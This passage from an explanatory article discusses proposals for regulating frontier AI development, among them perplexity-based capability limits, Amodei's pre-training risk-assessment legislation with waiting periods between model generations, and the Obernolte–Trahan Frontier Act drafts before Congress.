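Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and several others, including one that makes it hard to space the limits. In a passage quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, he explains that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed half of its avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but less than a quarter if the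 floor is 0.40. Regulators who set limits at equal intervals could allow a much bigger jump in intelligence at the last step than at the first.

thezvi thinks the scores would be useful even before laboratories can compare them, because what matters most at first is how quickly each company's own models improve. He and Calvin want Anthropic to publish its figures too. thezvi noted that securities law might make this difficult until 14 December, when the quiet period after Anthropic's share offering ends.

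A limit on how fast scores rise would also need less agreement between companies. Each could promise, for example, to improve its score by no more than 0.05 in six months on a fixed test set held by an outside auditor. Rivals could check that promise without knowing whether a score of 0.76 meant the same thing at different companies. The limit wouldn't stop a company that was already dangerously far ahead, and it would still miss progress in reasoning.

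### Amodei's proposal

The same day, Amodei proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the model. According to Mathur, regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

This proposal is clearer about who decides. An outside body would rule on the evidence, and it could act before a model existed, so its oversight would cover the internal work that Calvin says Anthropic's compliance framework neglects. No company could excuse itself by pointing to a careless rival, at least within the United States. Companies would remain liable for harm even when they followed the rules, and states could pass stricter laws.

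Under Amodei's proposal, a model that crossed certain capability thresholds would need a corresponding improvement in safety and security, but he doesn't set the thresholds or explain how to match a gain in capability with a gain in safety. He doesn't quantify "unacceptable" risk either, so even if an independent regulator made the decisions, developers would struggle to predict them.

Amodei is most specific about the waiting period. If a new model can't help with research on its successor for 90 days, a company can go through at most about four generations in a year, even if training takes no time. A 60-day wait allows six, and Anthropic's own 14-day trial allows 26. The rule limits the number of generations but not how much each one improves on the last, so progress could still speed up if the improvements got bigger. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports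 a similar worry from Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who said that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating".

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so companies could continue as before with "a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem if regulators approve a model whenever the tests are inconclusive. It would be less serious if the law told regulators to refuse approval by default in such cases, though they would then sometimes block harmless models.

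Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would support them. He noted that the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and prevented the government from blocking a dangerous model unless the harm was imminent. Amodei has accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, and now promises to make the new principles one of his top priorities. Anthropic could settle the doubt by publicly supporting a bill that contains them.

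### What Congress has before it

The October draft was a variation on the Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A new under secretary would license independent organizations to assess the companies.

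The word "imminent" fits a model that is already attacking hospitals, but it fits much less well when a model automates AI research, because the danger might come from that model's successors a year or two later. A commerce secretary who tried to stop the work at that stage could lose in court, even if every expert agreed that the long-term risk was high.

An earlier discussion draft by the same two sponsors had a harsher penalty than California's. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that companies could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Licensed auditors would have checked every six months whether developers followed their safety plans. But developers would still have written those plans themselves, and for three years states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build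 AI systems.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation, but that the White House may not be receptive. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.
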